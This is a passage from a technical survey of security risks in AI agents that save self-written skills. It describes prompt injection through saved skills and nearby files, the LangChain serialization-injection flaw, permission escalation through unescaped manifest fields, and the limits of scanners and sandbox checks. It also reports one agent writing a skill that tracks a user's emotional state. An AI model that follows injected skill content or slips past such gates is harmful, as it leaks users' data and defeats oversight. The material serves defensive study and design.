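Biba's low-water-mark rule would give the altered skill the PDF's low integrity level. A harness that exempts self-written skills from checks effectively gives them the agent's original level. This would be correct only if nothing the agent read could influence what it wrote, which isn't true of an agent that learns procedures from its work.

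Researchers have begun to test for delayed harm. *SkillHarm* (2026) covers attacks in which one task alters a saved skill and the harm occurs only when a later task reuses it.

### Forty scenarios on two agents

Lin and colleagues tested how easily harmful content becomes a saved skill. They compared two open-source assistants that people run on their own machines, Hermes v0.15.1 and OpenClaw v2026.6.2, both running GPT-5. They wrote 40 scenarios, ten for each of four kinds of harm: corrupting what the agent does, leaking the system's information, using up its resources, and collecting private data about its users. They ran each scenario three times.

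On Hermes, the content could arrive as an installed skill, which the scanner inspects, or the background review could turn a conversation into a skill, which the scanner doesn't inspect by default. Through the background review, Hermes saved a harmful skill in all 40 scenarios, in every run. When the content came in as an installed skill, the scanner stopped one of the 40 scenarios. It flagged three more in one run out of three, but those attacks still succeeded.

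OpenClaw saved none of the 40. It placed each proposed skill in a queue, where it would stay inactive until the user accepted it.

Nous Research is wrong to exempt the Hermes agent's own skills from the scanner, but ending the exemption wouldn't be enough. If the scanner performed as badly on those skills as it did on installed ones, it would still stop only about one scenario in 40.

OpenClaw got a perfect score because its queue held every proposal, whatever it contained, and Lin and colleagues counted a held proposal as a blocked attack. The queue would have held 40 useful skills as well. No human reviewer took part, and a user who approved everything would have brought the score down to zero. The result does show that nothing became active without a decision, which is necessary for a reviewer to be of any use.

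For Hermes, success meant that the harmful skill was saved to disk and stayed there. That is the second step in the invoice example, and it doesn't measure how often a later session would load the skill and act on it. The figure of 40 out of 40 also isn't a success rate for prompt injection alone, because it includes other kinds of scenarios. In one, a user confides that work has been stressful, and the agent writes a skill that looks for signs of the user's emotional state. This is a serious privacy failure, but the user wasn't attacking anything, so it belongs with the honest but flawed tools.

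Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the systems to how each one learns. The two also differ in how they store memories, what triggers learning and how readily they act when uncertain, and a comparison of two products can't separate these effects. The queue's effect is clearer, since a skill waiting for approval can't run.

The paper contradicts itself in several places about the scanner. In the results, the scanner stopped one of 40 scenarios (2.5%), but in the conclusion it blocked five of eight. The abstract applies the 2.5% figure to the self-writing route, where the scanner never ran. One passage describes a scanner that uses fixed analysis, and another describes a language model. I am therefore inclined to put little weight on the exact scanner figure. The result for the self-writing route is the same throughout.

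### Checking the two designs against their manuals

Some of the paper's contrast between the products doesn't match their documentation. Lin and colleagues describe Hermes as a system that saves what it learns as executable Python files, with no human approval. In Nous Research's manual, a skill is a document with optional scripts, and users can separately turn on an approval gate and a content scanner for the skills the agent writes. The manual covers a later version than the one Lin and colleagues tested, so Nous Research may have added some of these features since. In either case, approval is off by default, and the paper's main result concerns the default.

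Lin and colleagues' account of OpenClaw's queue matches its manual. The manual's *Skill Workshop* page, from June 2026, describes each new skill as a proposal that becomes live only when someone applies it. But these proposals contain full skill files and can include supporting files, so once the user accepts one, it is the same sort of artifact as a Hermes skill. Lin and colleagues instead describe OpenClaw's learned material as plain data that can't run, in contrast to the code that Hermes saves.

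OpenClaw has also changed its default since the test. According to the current *Skill Workshop* page, learned skills take effect immediately unless the user selects a mode for reviewing them first. The score of 40 out of 40 therefore applies to a design that new users no longer get by default. OpenClaw saves the previous version before each change so the user can undo it, and it refuses to save a skill if its scanner reports a critical problem.

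### When the request is harmless but the files aren't

A saved harmful skill does damage only if a later session follows it. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents follow harmful material in skills and the files around them when the user has asked for something legitimate. They built 155 cases from 47 ordinary tasks by altering the skill's guidance, helper scripts, reference documents, stored memories or other local files. A program written for each case then checked the files and records the agent left for evidence of the unsafe action.

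The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest rate among nine combinations of harness and model. The highest rate was 50.3%, for Codex with GLM-5.1. In Claude Code, the rate for GLM-5.1 was 33.5%, while MiniMax-M2.7 had nearly the same rate in both harnesses. A safety score for a model alone can therefore mislead a user who runs it in a different harness.

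Agents were much easier to steer with misleading context than with altered software. Attacks through examples, summaries and reference material succeeded in 58.7% of cases on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks through scripts, loaders and other parts of the running environment. Self-written skills consist largely of prose, so they are exposed to the more successful kind of attack.

Good performance on the task offered little protection against the attacks. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 42.6% of the original tasks, more than any other combination, yet the attacks succeeded in 41.8% of its cases. Some attacks succeeded in runs that fully completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the finished work could have missed them. Overall, though, the attacks reduced task completion. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of the tasks with clean files and 31.7% with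 altered ones.

Jin and colleagues also tried two defenses on that subset. Written security guidance for Codex reduced the number of successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Runtime checks for Claude Code blocked several risky tool calls but did not lower the overall success rate of the attacks.

The researchers planted the harmful material themselves, and the benchmark doesn't cover skills that change over time. It therefore provides no direct evidence on whether an agent trusts skills it wrote more or less than skills written by others. But Hermes loads both the same way, so an agent has no obvious reason to be more suspicious of a skill it wrote.

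### Whether self-written skills improve performance

These risks might be worth accepting if self-written skills made agents much more capable. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work, and each attempt passes or fails an automatic test. People with experience in the relevant field supplied the skills, which had to contain general expertise rather than the answer to a particular task.

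Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved. On three of them, Li, Liu and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those:

| Harness and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
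| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents would have done better with no skills. The researchers examined the runs and found three causes: sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes it put effort into writing skills instead of working on the task, and sometimes it followed a skill that was wrong but confidently worded. Only the last cause concerns the quality of the skills' content, so the loss of 8 to 12 points doesn't measure how bad the skills were.

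The loss was smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that agents using self-written skills in that version scored an average of 1.3 points below the no-skills baseline. The tasks and models have changed since, so the later loss of about 10 points doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

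Even so, the test differs from what Hermes does, because in SkillsBench the agent writes its skills before it has tried the task and can draw only on what the model already knows. The invoice agent writes its skill after filing several invoices, making a mistake and hearing about it from the user. It then reuses the skill, which spreads the effort of writing it over many tasks. The benchmark doesn't measure this kind of learning from experience.

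The evidence is better for skills that agents revise after seeing their mistakes. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrote five public skills for finding security flaws in Linux. The system compared the agent's reports with known flaws, identified why the agent had missed some of them, and changed the instructions based on what it found. In tests on 100 flaws not used in the revision, the new versions raised the share of fully correct reports (those with the right function, line of code and type of flaw) from 6.05% to 11.20% across four models.

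That is nearly double, though the revised skills still missed most of the flaws. The researchers also already knew the right answers, which gave the system an advantage that a personal assistant often lacks. Voyager got similarly clear feedback from Minecraft, while the SkillsBench agents wrote their skills without such feedback. This plausibly explains the difference in results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

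An agent that learns only from whether it completed the task can keep a harmful step that doesn't affect the result. Some systems also use safety violations to decide what to revise. Xue and colleagues mention one of these, TRUSS, in their review of earlier work.

Skills written by people can also lower performance. Curated skills reduced the pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, typically because they prescribed a heavy procedure that the task didn't need. The most comprehensive skills raised pass rates by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. An agent that adds a lesson to its skill after every task could therefore make the skill less useful as well as harder to review.

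Li, Liu and colleagues propose that each skill come with a description of where it applies, what resources it is likely to use and what simpler method to use when it doesn't fit. They aim to improve performance, but describing a skill's scope would also help with the misuse that Shao and colleagues found. If the invoice skill were labeled as handling only bills in dollars, the agent would have a reason not to use it on the Swiss one.

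## Serialization injection in agent software

A hostile sentence in a saved skill does harm only if a model later reads and follows it, but saved text can also exploit flaws in ordinary software. In serialization injection, a program saves data and, when it loads that data again, treats part of it as structure that the program itself wrote. In December 2025, LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, fixed a critical flaw of this kind.

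### Writing data out and reading it back

A running program holds its data as objects in memory. An object might represent an invoice, with a supplier, date and total, or a connection to a language model, with an address and a password. Serialization turns objects into text or bytes that the program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds the objects. Agent frameworks do both all the time, for conversation histories, caches, logs and checkpoints (saved states from which an agent can resume a task).

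The stored form has to show what type each part is. JSON, a common text format, can distinguish a number from text but has no notation for a chat message or a model connection. A framework can mark such objects with a reserved word, which makes the program reading the data build an object of a certain type. The program treats anything without this marker as plain data.

A safe format must keep the round-trip property. For every value x that the program can save,

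read(write(x)) = x

Serialized data must keep both its content and its type when it is read back. Text must come back as text, even if it looks like a setting or an object.

To see how this can fail, suppose the invoice agent keeps a file of settings and one-line notes. A line that begins with "#" is a setting, and any other line is a note. The program that writes the file puts "#" in front of each setting and copies each note unchanged.

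| What the agent saves | Line in the file | What the program reads back |
|---|---|---|
| Setting: currency = USD | #currency = USD | Setting: currency = USD |
| Note: Paid by bank transfer | Paid by bank transfer | Note: Paid by bank transfer |
| Note: #4471 replaces last month's invoice | #4471 replaces last month's invoice | Setting: 4471 replaces last month's invoice |

The supplier in the last row only wanted to mention an invoice number, and the mistake would probably cause nothing worse than an error message. But a supplier who knew the format could word a note so that it matched a real setting. The agent would save it as a note, which it is allowed to do, and nobody would need to edit the file afterward.

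The usual fix is escaping, in which the writer changes data so that it can't resemble structure and the reader reverses the change. Here the writer could put a backslash before any note that begins with "#", and the reader could remove it. The writer must also add a backslash to notes that already begin with one, or the reader would remove a character that belonged to the note. No note in the file then begins with "#", so the reader can't mistake a note for a setting.

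### How it differs from similar weaknesses

Several weaknesses involve data that ends up controlling something, but they arise at different points and need different remedies:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Serialization injection | A program saves data without escaping it and later reads it as structure | Escape the data when writing |
| Unsafe deserialization in general | A program builds whatever objects a file describes, though it has no reason to trust the file | Refuse untrusted files, or limit the types of object |
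| SQL injection | A program pastes text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text | Prepared statements |
| Prompt injection | A model follows text it reads as if the user had written it | None that is complete |

Serialization injection is one route to unsafe deserialization. It works because the program trusts a file it wrote itself. The public catalogs put both under CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", so the heading alone doesn't show whether the fault was in the code that wrote the file or the code that read it.

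Python's built-in pickle format illustrates the difference. A pickle file can satisfy the round-trip property and still be dangerous, because it can carry instructions that run when a program loads it. OSV's *LlamaIndex has Incomplete Documentation of Program Execution related to JsonPickleSerializer component* (2026) covers a case in LlamaIndex, another agent framework. Some versions fell back to pickle, which created a risk even though no marker was confused with data.

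LangGraph, a related framework for long-running agents, had two similar flaws in how it loaded checkpoints. GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* (2026) describes one from March 2026, and OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) describes one from June, rated 6.8 out of 10 for severity. In both, the attacker first had to be able to change the stored checkpoints. According to OSV's entry, someone with that access has usually caused a serious incident already. An attacker using serialization injection needs much less access and only has to get text into a field that the program saves.

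An earlier LangGraph flaw is harder to classify. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) that LangGraph switched to a fallback format when its normal one failed, and that data saved in the fallback format could run code when LangGraph read it back. The flaw resembles serialization injection because the data being saved determined whether LangGraph switched formats, but the danger came from what LangGraph could construct when reading the data.

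SQL injection is closer in mechanism, since in both cases a program fails to keep text separate from commands. They differ mostly in timing, because a database acts on the command at once, while a serialized record may sit in a cache for weeks. LangGraph has also had a SQL injection flaw. The security company Check Point found that in some self-hosted installations, an attacker could combine it with the checkpoint flaw from March, which is unsafe deserialization rather than serialization injection. The problem didn't affect LangChain's managed platform, and patches now exist for all the flaws involved.

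Unlike prompt injection, which depends on whether a model complies, serialization injection exploits an error in ordinary code that occurs every time the code handles the same input. The two can occur together, as they could in LangChain.

### The LangChain flaw

LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key. Its dumps() and dumpd() functions write objects out, and load() and loads() rebuild them. The writing functions didn't escape ordinary data that contained the reserved key, so LangChain treated that data as one of its own objects when reading it back. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-68664.

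A model's reply reaches LangChain as text plus extra fields, such as metadata about the response. According to the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the most common attack route was to influence the contents of these fields by prompt injection, so an attacker didn't need to send the application a saved file. LangChain then saved and reloaded the fields during normal work, such as streaming a reply or keeping a message history. The advisory lists 12 affected uses and warns developers that "trusting your own serialization output makes you vulnerable" if outside data can contain the marker.

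An attacker could steal secrets. Programs often receive passwords and access keys as environment variables, which are named values supplied by the operating system, and load() could look these up by default while rebuilding an object. The attacker could also make LangChain create objects and choose their settings, and some objects contact a server or open files as soon as they are created. LangChain already built objects only from a set of approved packages, which limited the damage.

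Sources disagree about whether the flaw let attackers run any code they liked. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* says it did. Yarden Porat, who found the flaw while working at the security company Cyata, reports finding no way to run code through loading alone, though code could run if the application later used a rebuilt template (Cyata, 2025). Porat's account seems more reliable because it rests on direct testing. Red Hat also rates the effect on data integrity as low, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that attackers could run any code.

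GitHub, which issued the catalog entry, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, and Red Hat agreed. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 8.2. The scores differ only because GitHub and Red Hat judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable software, and the database did not. An attacker who obtains an application's cloud keys can reach whatever those keys open, so the higher score seems reasonable for most agents.

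Porat reported the flaw on December 4, 2025, and LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day. The advisory appeared on December 23 (Cyata's timeline gives the 24th). NVD lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the first fixed versions. LangChain paid Porat $4,000, when it had paid at most $125 for any earlier report.

The fix changed four things:

- The writing functions now wrap any ordinary data that contains the reserved key in a second marker. The reader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as data.
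- The reader builds only types on an allowlist, which by default covers LangChain's core types.
- The reader no longer looks up secrets in environment variables unless the developer turns this on.
- The reader blocks by default a template format that can run code.

Only the first of these fixes the round trip. The others limit the harm if something still gets through. They also matter because a new writer can't add escaping to records that an old version has already saved.

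LangChain's JavaScript version left the same marker unescaped in the method that prepares objects for JSON, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68665*. Versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package fixed this. OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 8.6. Implementations in two languages had the same omission, which suggests that it came more from the format's design than from one programmer's mistake.

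### Cases from 2026

In May 2026, LangChain published another flaw, CVE-2026-44843, scored 8.2. OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) explains that some older parts of the framework still accepted every type on LangChain's full list when they reloaded a run's inputs and outputs. An application was exposed only if it accepted structured data from outsiders, passed it on without checking its shape, and used one of the older functions. In versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, LangChain fixed this flaw and closed a gap in the escaping added in December. It also decided to retire the older functions.

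One possible effect was a false message in the saved chat history. A model that later read the history would process the message as part of the conversation, so a mistake in a data format could cause a lasting prompt injection. The injection would persist like a hostile step in a skill, except that the agent needn't have chosen to save anything.

The May case combines an allowlist that was too broad with incomplete escaping. Another report from that month involves only the loading of saved data. Nuka AI (2026) reported that Haystack, a framework from deepset, passed every saved parameter to the component it was rebuilding and didn't remove a flag named "unsafe". This report is the researcher's own disclosure, so it carries less weight than a vendor-confirmed advisory. If the report is correct, a saved file containing the flag could turn off a protection.

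By August, Porat had moved to Check Point and, with Shahar Tal, presented 11 flaws in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat security conference. The frameworks included products from Microsoft and Google, according to Forkast's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*. Insecure deserialization was only one of several types of flaw among the 11.

These sources describe flaws that researchers found and vendors mostly fixed. They don't report attacks on real users, so they don't show how often anyone has exploited this kind of weakness.

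### Free text and authority in one file

None of the documented cases involves a skill's permission manifest. The link to manifests is an inference from how the files are built, and it holds only for some designs.

A SKILL.md file can hold a description, which is free text, next to a list of pre-approved tools, a field that Evans found could let commands run without a prompt. Suppose a harness lets the invoice agent supply the description but lets only the user set the list of tools. The harness then writes both into one file. Let a be the authority the user has set and c the content the agent supplies. The file is safe in this respect if, for every possible c,

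authority(read(write(a, c))) = a

The condition requires that nothing the agent writes in the description can change what the harness reads as permissions. It can fail if the harness pastes the description into the header without escaping it. The harness might then read part of the description as a separate field, and the granted permissions G would grow without a decision by the user. This is privilege escalation, and it could happen even if the agent had only copied a supplier's wording into the description and did not know its effect.

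The condition is weaker than the full round trip, because a writer that deleted every awkward character would lose some of the agent's text but keep *a* intact. Standard libraries for YAML, the notation used in skill headers, quote awkward text automatically, so the risk is greatest in programs that assemble a header by joining pieces of text.

Escaping matters where an agent controls some fields of a file but not others, an arrangement a careful vendor might well choose. It is irrelevant if the agent may write the whole file. In Hermes, for example, the agent can replace all of SKILL.md, so it could add a permission field openly. An injected permission field also grants nothing by itself if the harness ignores such fields or treats them as requests that the user has yet to approve.

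It can also be hard to tell which fields carry authority. LangChain's current documentation, *load*, tells developers to treat a saved object as "executable configuration rather than plain text". (LangChain calls these objects manifests, a broader use of the word than in "permission manifest".) A saved model connection may include the web address where the program sends its requests. The address isn't labeled as a permission, but whoever sets it decides who receives the firm's data. If an agent may edit settings considered harmless, someone has to check that the address isn't among them.

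### Defenses in the format

Escaping is the direct remedy because it restores the round-trip property. Developers can test for that property by saving text that contains every marker in the format, alone and nested inside other data, and checking that it all comes back as text. Ordinary test data would rarely reveal the problem. In LangChain, the missing escape went unnoticed for about two and a half years, by Porat's count. The gap that followed in May shows that escaping rules written for one framework are easy to get slightly wrong, and a widely used library is usually a better choice than a new set of rules.

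A strict schema specifies which fields a file may contain and the type of each. According to OSV's entry for the May flaw, applications that force input into such a shape before passing it to LangChain, for instance by reducing it to plain text, are unlikely to be exposed. For the invoice skill, a schema could require the description to be a single piece of text and reject any unknown or repeated field. But a schema doesn't check who supplied a field, so the file may pass if text from the description has turned into a valid list of tools.

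An allowlist limits which types of object a program will build from serialized data. LangChain offers several, from a list that the developer writes out to one that covers every supported type. Its documentation now calls the default list unsafe for untrusted files, although that list was part of the December fix. A code example on the same page still labels it "recommended". For outside data, LangChain advises allowing only chat messages or a short explicit list. An allowlist doesn't restrict the settings of the types it permits, so an allowed model connection can still point to an attacker's server.

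The most thorough defense is to store a skill's permissions separately from its content. The agent writes the skill's description and instructions in one file, and the harness keeps the permissions in another that the agent can't write to. The harness then reads the user's decision from a file that contains none of the agent's text, so a mistake in escaping that text can't change the decision. The harness still has to know which permissions belong to which skill. If it matches them by name, an agent could give a new skill the name of an old one and inherit its permissions. Matching by content hash prevents this, but the user then has to decide again after every edit.

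Even with separate storage, a skill's instructions can steer the model within the skill's permissions, and an unescaped description can corrupt other fields in its own file.

### Whether this is an old bug with a new name

Programmers knew about unsafe deserialization long before language-model agents existed, and the technique of escaping is even older. LangChain's flaw is cataloged in the same category as thousands of flaws in ordinary business software. One view is that agent frameworks have repeated a known mistake, and that giving it a separate name only makes it sound new.

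The objection is right about the mechanism, so a developer can close a serialization injection completely, which nobody can yet do for prompt injection. The separate name still has some practical use. "Deserialization of untrusted data" directs attention to the function that reads the data, and Porat examined that function for a long time before noticing that the fault was in the function that writes it.

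Check Point argues that old flaws become much more dangerous inside agent frameworks, because the frameworks have a lot of access and trust. That is true of many installations, but a payroll server with the same keys would be just as exposed. This added danger is a reason to reduce the authority H of the process that runs the agent, but the flaw itself is not new.

In agent software, dangerous data can arrive in the model's replies. Developers know that a web form carries text from strangers, but a model's reply looks like the output of their own system. Its neat fields seem to need no checking, although a stranger's document may have shaped them. In most software, the developer fixes the structure and outsiders supply the content, so it is clear what to escape. But an agent that writes its own skills may write both descriptions and settings entries, and no escaping rule can determine which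 of the two it was allowed to write.

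## Automatic checks before a new tool is used

Escaping and strict schemas protect the structure of a saved skill, but they don't show whether the skill is safe to run. A well-formed skill can still contain an instruction to send every invoice to an outside address. A harness can guard against this with a review gate, which keeps a new artifact inactive until a check or a person accepts it. At an automatic gate, a program makes that decision.

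### Three kinds of check

A pattern scanner compares a skill's files with a list of warning signs, such as code that reads passwords. Alternatively, a language model can read the skill and judge it. In a trial run, an agent uses the skill in a sandbox, usually with made-up data, while other software records what it does.

| Check | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan | Known warning signs in text and code | The purpose of a line, and dangers not on the list |
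| Judgment by a language model | Whether the instructions and code fit the skill's stated purpose | What happens when the skill runs |
| Trial run in a sandbox | The agent's actions in the situations tested | Anything that happens only in other situations |

Suppose the invoice skill includes a step that sends each bill to an outside address. A pattern scanner might find the code that makes the connection. A language model might flag the step as unnecessary for filing an invoice. In a trial run, the software would record the attempt only if the test invoice led the agent to that step.

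Scanners with different methods tend to flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. One was a pattern scanner. Another, VirusTotal, pools the results of about 70 antivirus engines. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, combines fixed rules with a language model and looks for problems such as excessive authority. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those had a flag from only one, and all three flagged only 468.

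The marketplace's automated review rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14. Among the 25,504 skills rated merely suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. A language model produced nearly all these ratings, so the study measures agreement between the scanners, not their accuracy. Still, their disagreement is a good reason to use more than one kind of check. Antivirus engines are probably the least useful for self-written skills, because they mostly recognize files and addresses that someone has already reported.

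### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property and others don't, no automatic check can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example "This agent only accesses approved APIs" (interfaces through which programs use a service).

No checker can tell for every script whether it will send an email. The reason is similar to the one behind the 1976 result on leaking rights. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program P that doesn't send email, and write a script that runs P and then sends an email. The script sends the email exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether P finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

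Rice's theorem covers the results a program computes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to what a program does while it runs, such as the operations it carries out. A single trial run can prove that a script sends email, but no finite number of runs can prove, for scripts in general, that a script never will send it.

The theorem doesn't prevent a checker from being right about a particular script. A person or program can often prove that a twenty-line ledger script never uses the network. A checker can also reject every harmful script if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. That is reasonable for a check before use, because the agent can rewrite a rejected script in a simpler form. A harness can make checking easier by limiting scripts to a few approved operations.

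The theorem does not prevent enforcement either. A sandbox without a network connection stops the script from sending email, even if no one could have predicted the attempt.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this kind of reasoning to a language model connected to a computer. They prove that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context, values and running time are all limited, as they are in practice, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, which means it has no known efficient solution. They conclude that guardrails and certifications will always be imperfect. This is a strong argument against relying on prediction alone. It has less force against a sandbox, which can block an action without predicting it, though a sandbox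 can't detect a false ledger entry.

### How TRUSS checks a skill

TRUSS, a system for generating skills, combines inspection with a trial run. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027), in *TRUSS*, a paper from August 2026 for a conference the following year, describe a cycle with four stages:

1. **Generation.** A language model writes a complete skill from source material, including any scripts. TRUSS freezes the files and computes a content hash, so that every later finding refers to this exact version.
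2. **Static inspection.** TRUSS examines the files without running them. It looks for evidence that the procedure will work and applies nine safety properties. If the code can do more than the description declares, the inspection covers the extra abilities too. Questions that the files can't answer go on a list for the next stage.
3. **Supervised run.** An agent loads the skill in a disposable sandbox with made-up data. Every action it requests goes through a program that can block it, and web requests reach only imitation services. A blocked attempt still counts as a violation. TRUSS also plants fake secrets to track where information goes, and looks for anything left behind after cleanup.
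4. **Repair.** A language model revises the parts of the skill responsible for each failure. The new version gets a new hash and goes back to static inspection, because a repair can introduce a new problem.

TRUSS certifies the skill once it has settled every applicable question. If it reaches its revision limit first, it returns the skill uncertified, with a list of the remaining problems.

For the invoice skill, the nine properties would raise questions like these:

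| Property | Question | When TRUSS settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Control integrity | Do the instructions try to take over the agent's task? | Inspection |
| Access boundary | Does the skill use only the data it is allowed to use? | Inspection |
| Execution integrity | Does its code come from a trusted source? | Inspection |
| Lifecycle isolation | Does it leave anything running or stored after the task? | Both |
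| Resource boundedness | Do its effects stay within a set budget? | Both |
| Evidence integrity | Did the agent really file the invoices it reported filing? | Run |
| Authority integrity | Did someone entitled to do so authorize each important action? | Run |
| Composition integrity | Is it still safe in combination with other tools? | Both |
| Transaction safety | Do payments and other outside transactions follow the declared policy? | Both |

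Whether a tool stays within its access boundary is the sort of property Rice's theorem covers, so inspection can't always determine it correctly. The sandbox is still needed to catch violations that inspection misses.

### Perfect detection and surviving attacks

Zhang and colleagues first tested detection on 84 pairs of skills from SkillInject, a benchmark of attacks through skill files. Each pair had a clean skill and a copy with a malicious instruction added. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of altered skills that the check caught.

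| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's judgment alone | 44.64% | 19.05% |
| Static inspection | 81.55% | 94.05% |
| Full TRUSS | 100% | 100% |

The language model missed about four in five altered skills when relying only on its own judgment. Static inspection missed five of 84, and the supervised run resolved the remaining errors. Even with no misses among 84 altered skills, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3.5% at the 95% confidence level, assuming future attacks resemble those in the test.

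The repair test used the 155 cases of SkillSafetyBench, the benchmark of harmful material in skills and nearby files. Repair reduced the number of successful attacks from 60 (38.71%) to 30 (19.35%) with GPT-5.5, and from 72 (46.45%) to 46 (29.68%) with GPT-5.4. It didn't make any previously safe case unsafe.

Differences between the tests help explain why so many attacks survived despite perfect detection. On SkillInject, TRUSS only had to tell an altered skill from a clean one. On SkillSafetyBench, the repaired skill had to keep an agent from doing harm throughout a whole task. Finding a bad instruction doesn't guarantee a good repair, and some of that benchmark's harmful material is in memories or other local files that rewriting the skill may leave in place. Results also depend on the model that uses the skill. With GPT-5.5, 52.90% of cases ended with the task completed and no successful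 attack, compared with 23.87% for GPT-5.4.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining attacks partly to the limited range of situations in the supervised runs. If a harmful step occurs in a share p of situations and a gate tries k independent ones, the probability of missing it is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If a step occurs with only one invoice in 50, ten trials will miss it about 82% of the time, and 149 trials are needed for a 95% chance of catching it. A certificate from a trial run should therefore list the situations and the model it covers.

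The third test measured the quality of newly generated skills on the 187 tasks of SkillGenBench. An agent completed 17.11% of the tasks without skills, 29.95% with skills that a language model had written without further checking, and 52.94% with TRUSS skills. The share of tasks that passed the safety tests rose from 50.80% without skills to 100% with TRUSS.

In SkillsBench, by contrast, self-written skills made agents worse. TRUSS had the advantage of trying out and revising its skills, and in this test it was also given the type of task in advance. Its perfect safety score is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because it is based on the same kind of sandbox record that TRUSS uses to decide whether a skill is ready. The attacks that still succeeded on SkillSafetyBench, which has its own test programs, are better evidence of how a certified skill might perform elsewhere.

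### When agents write the checks

An agent can also write its own checks, which then need to be checked too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system from November 2026 that responds to a new risk by writing a guard tool. This is a short Python program that receives the user's request and the agent's planned action and reports whether it has detected a risk. EVOLVE merges new guard tools with similar ones it already has and keeps them for later tasks.

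On 252 records of agent behavior, GPT-4o correctly classified 62.70% as safe or unsafe on its own and 78.17% with help from a fixed collection of guard tools. It caught about 98% of the unsafe records either way, so the improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. The model's judgment alone was too strict here, but in the TRUSS test it missed most of the attacks, so it is hard to predict which way such a judge will err on a new kind of material.

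The guard tools were often flawed themselves. Yang and colleagues checked first drafts for ten common types of software weakness, including commands built from unchecked text and passwords stored in readable form. On average, over 20% of the drafts by DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o had at least one, even though the models had been instructed to avoid them. The figure was 50% for GPT-4o's tools for internet-connected devices.

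EVOLVE runs each tool in a sandbox and has a language model audit the code. If the audit finds a weakness, the model repairs the tool and audits it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards any tool that still fails. Auditing reduced the share of tools with weaknesses from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tools.

A model that audits its own repairs might learn to pass the audit without fixing the tools, so Yang and colleagues had four security researchers inspect samples without seeing the model's verdicts. The researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools before repair and in 26 of 360 after it. Of the 335 repaired tools that the model had passed, they judged six to be weak. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, at least for the ten types of weakness on the list. A guard tool can have none of these weaknesses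 and still fail to recognize the danger it was written to detect.

The same underlying model writes, audits and repairs the tools in separate calls, so a blind spot in the model could affect all three steps, even though Yang and colleagues call the audit independent. The two models with these error rates are no longer current, and newer ones may write better first drafts.

### False alarms

Checks that catch most harmful skills may also stop many harmless ones. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, ran SkillSpector's fixed rules, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The firm read all 276 serious findings the scanner reported and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, such as a warning about settings the firm keeps broad on purpose, and the other 269 were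 false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from text that quoted a hostile instruction in order to warn the agent against it.

The firm then planted ten harmful skills, and its gate blocked nine. The gate would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. This is one practitioner's test, using attacks the firm wrote itself, so blocking nine of ten is weak evidence of how the scanner would do against a real attacker.

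The consequences depend on how common harmful skills are. Let b be the share of skills that are harmful, r the share of harmful skills that the gate blocks, and f the share of harmless skills that it blocks. The share of blocked skills that are really harmful is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

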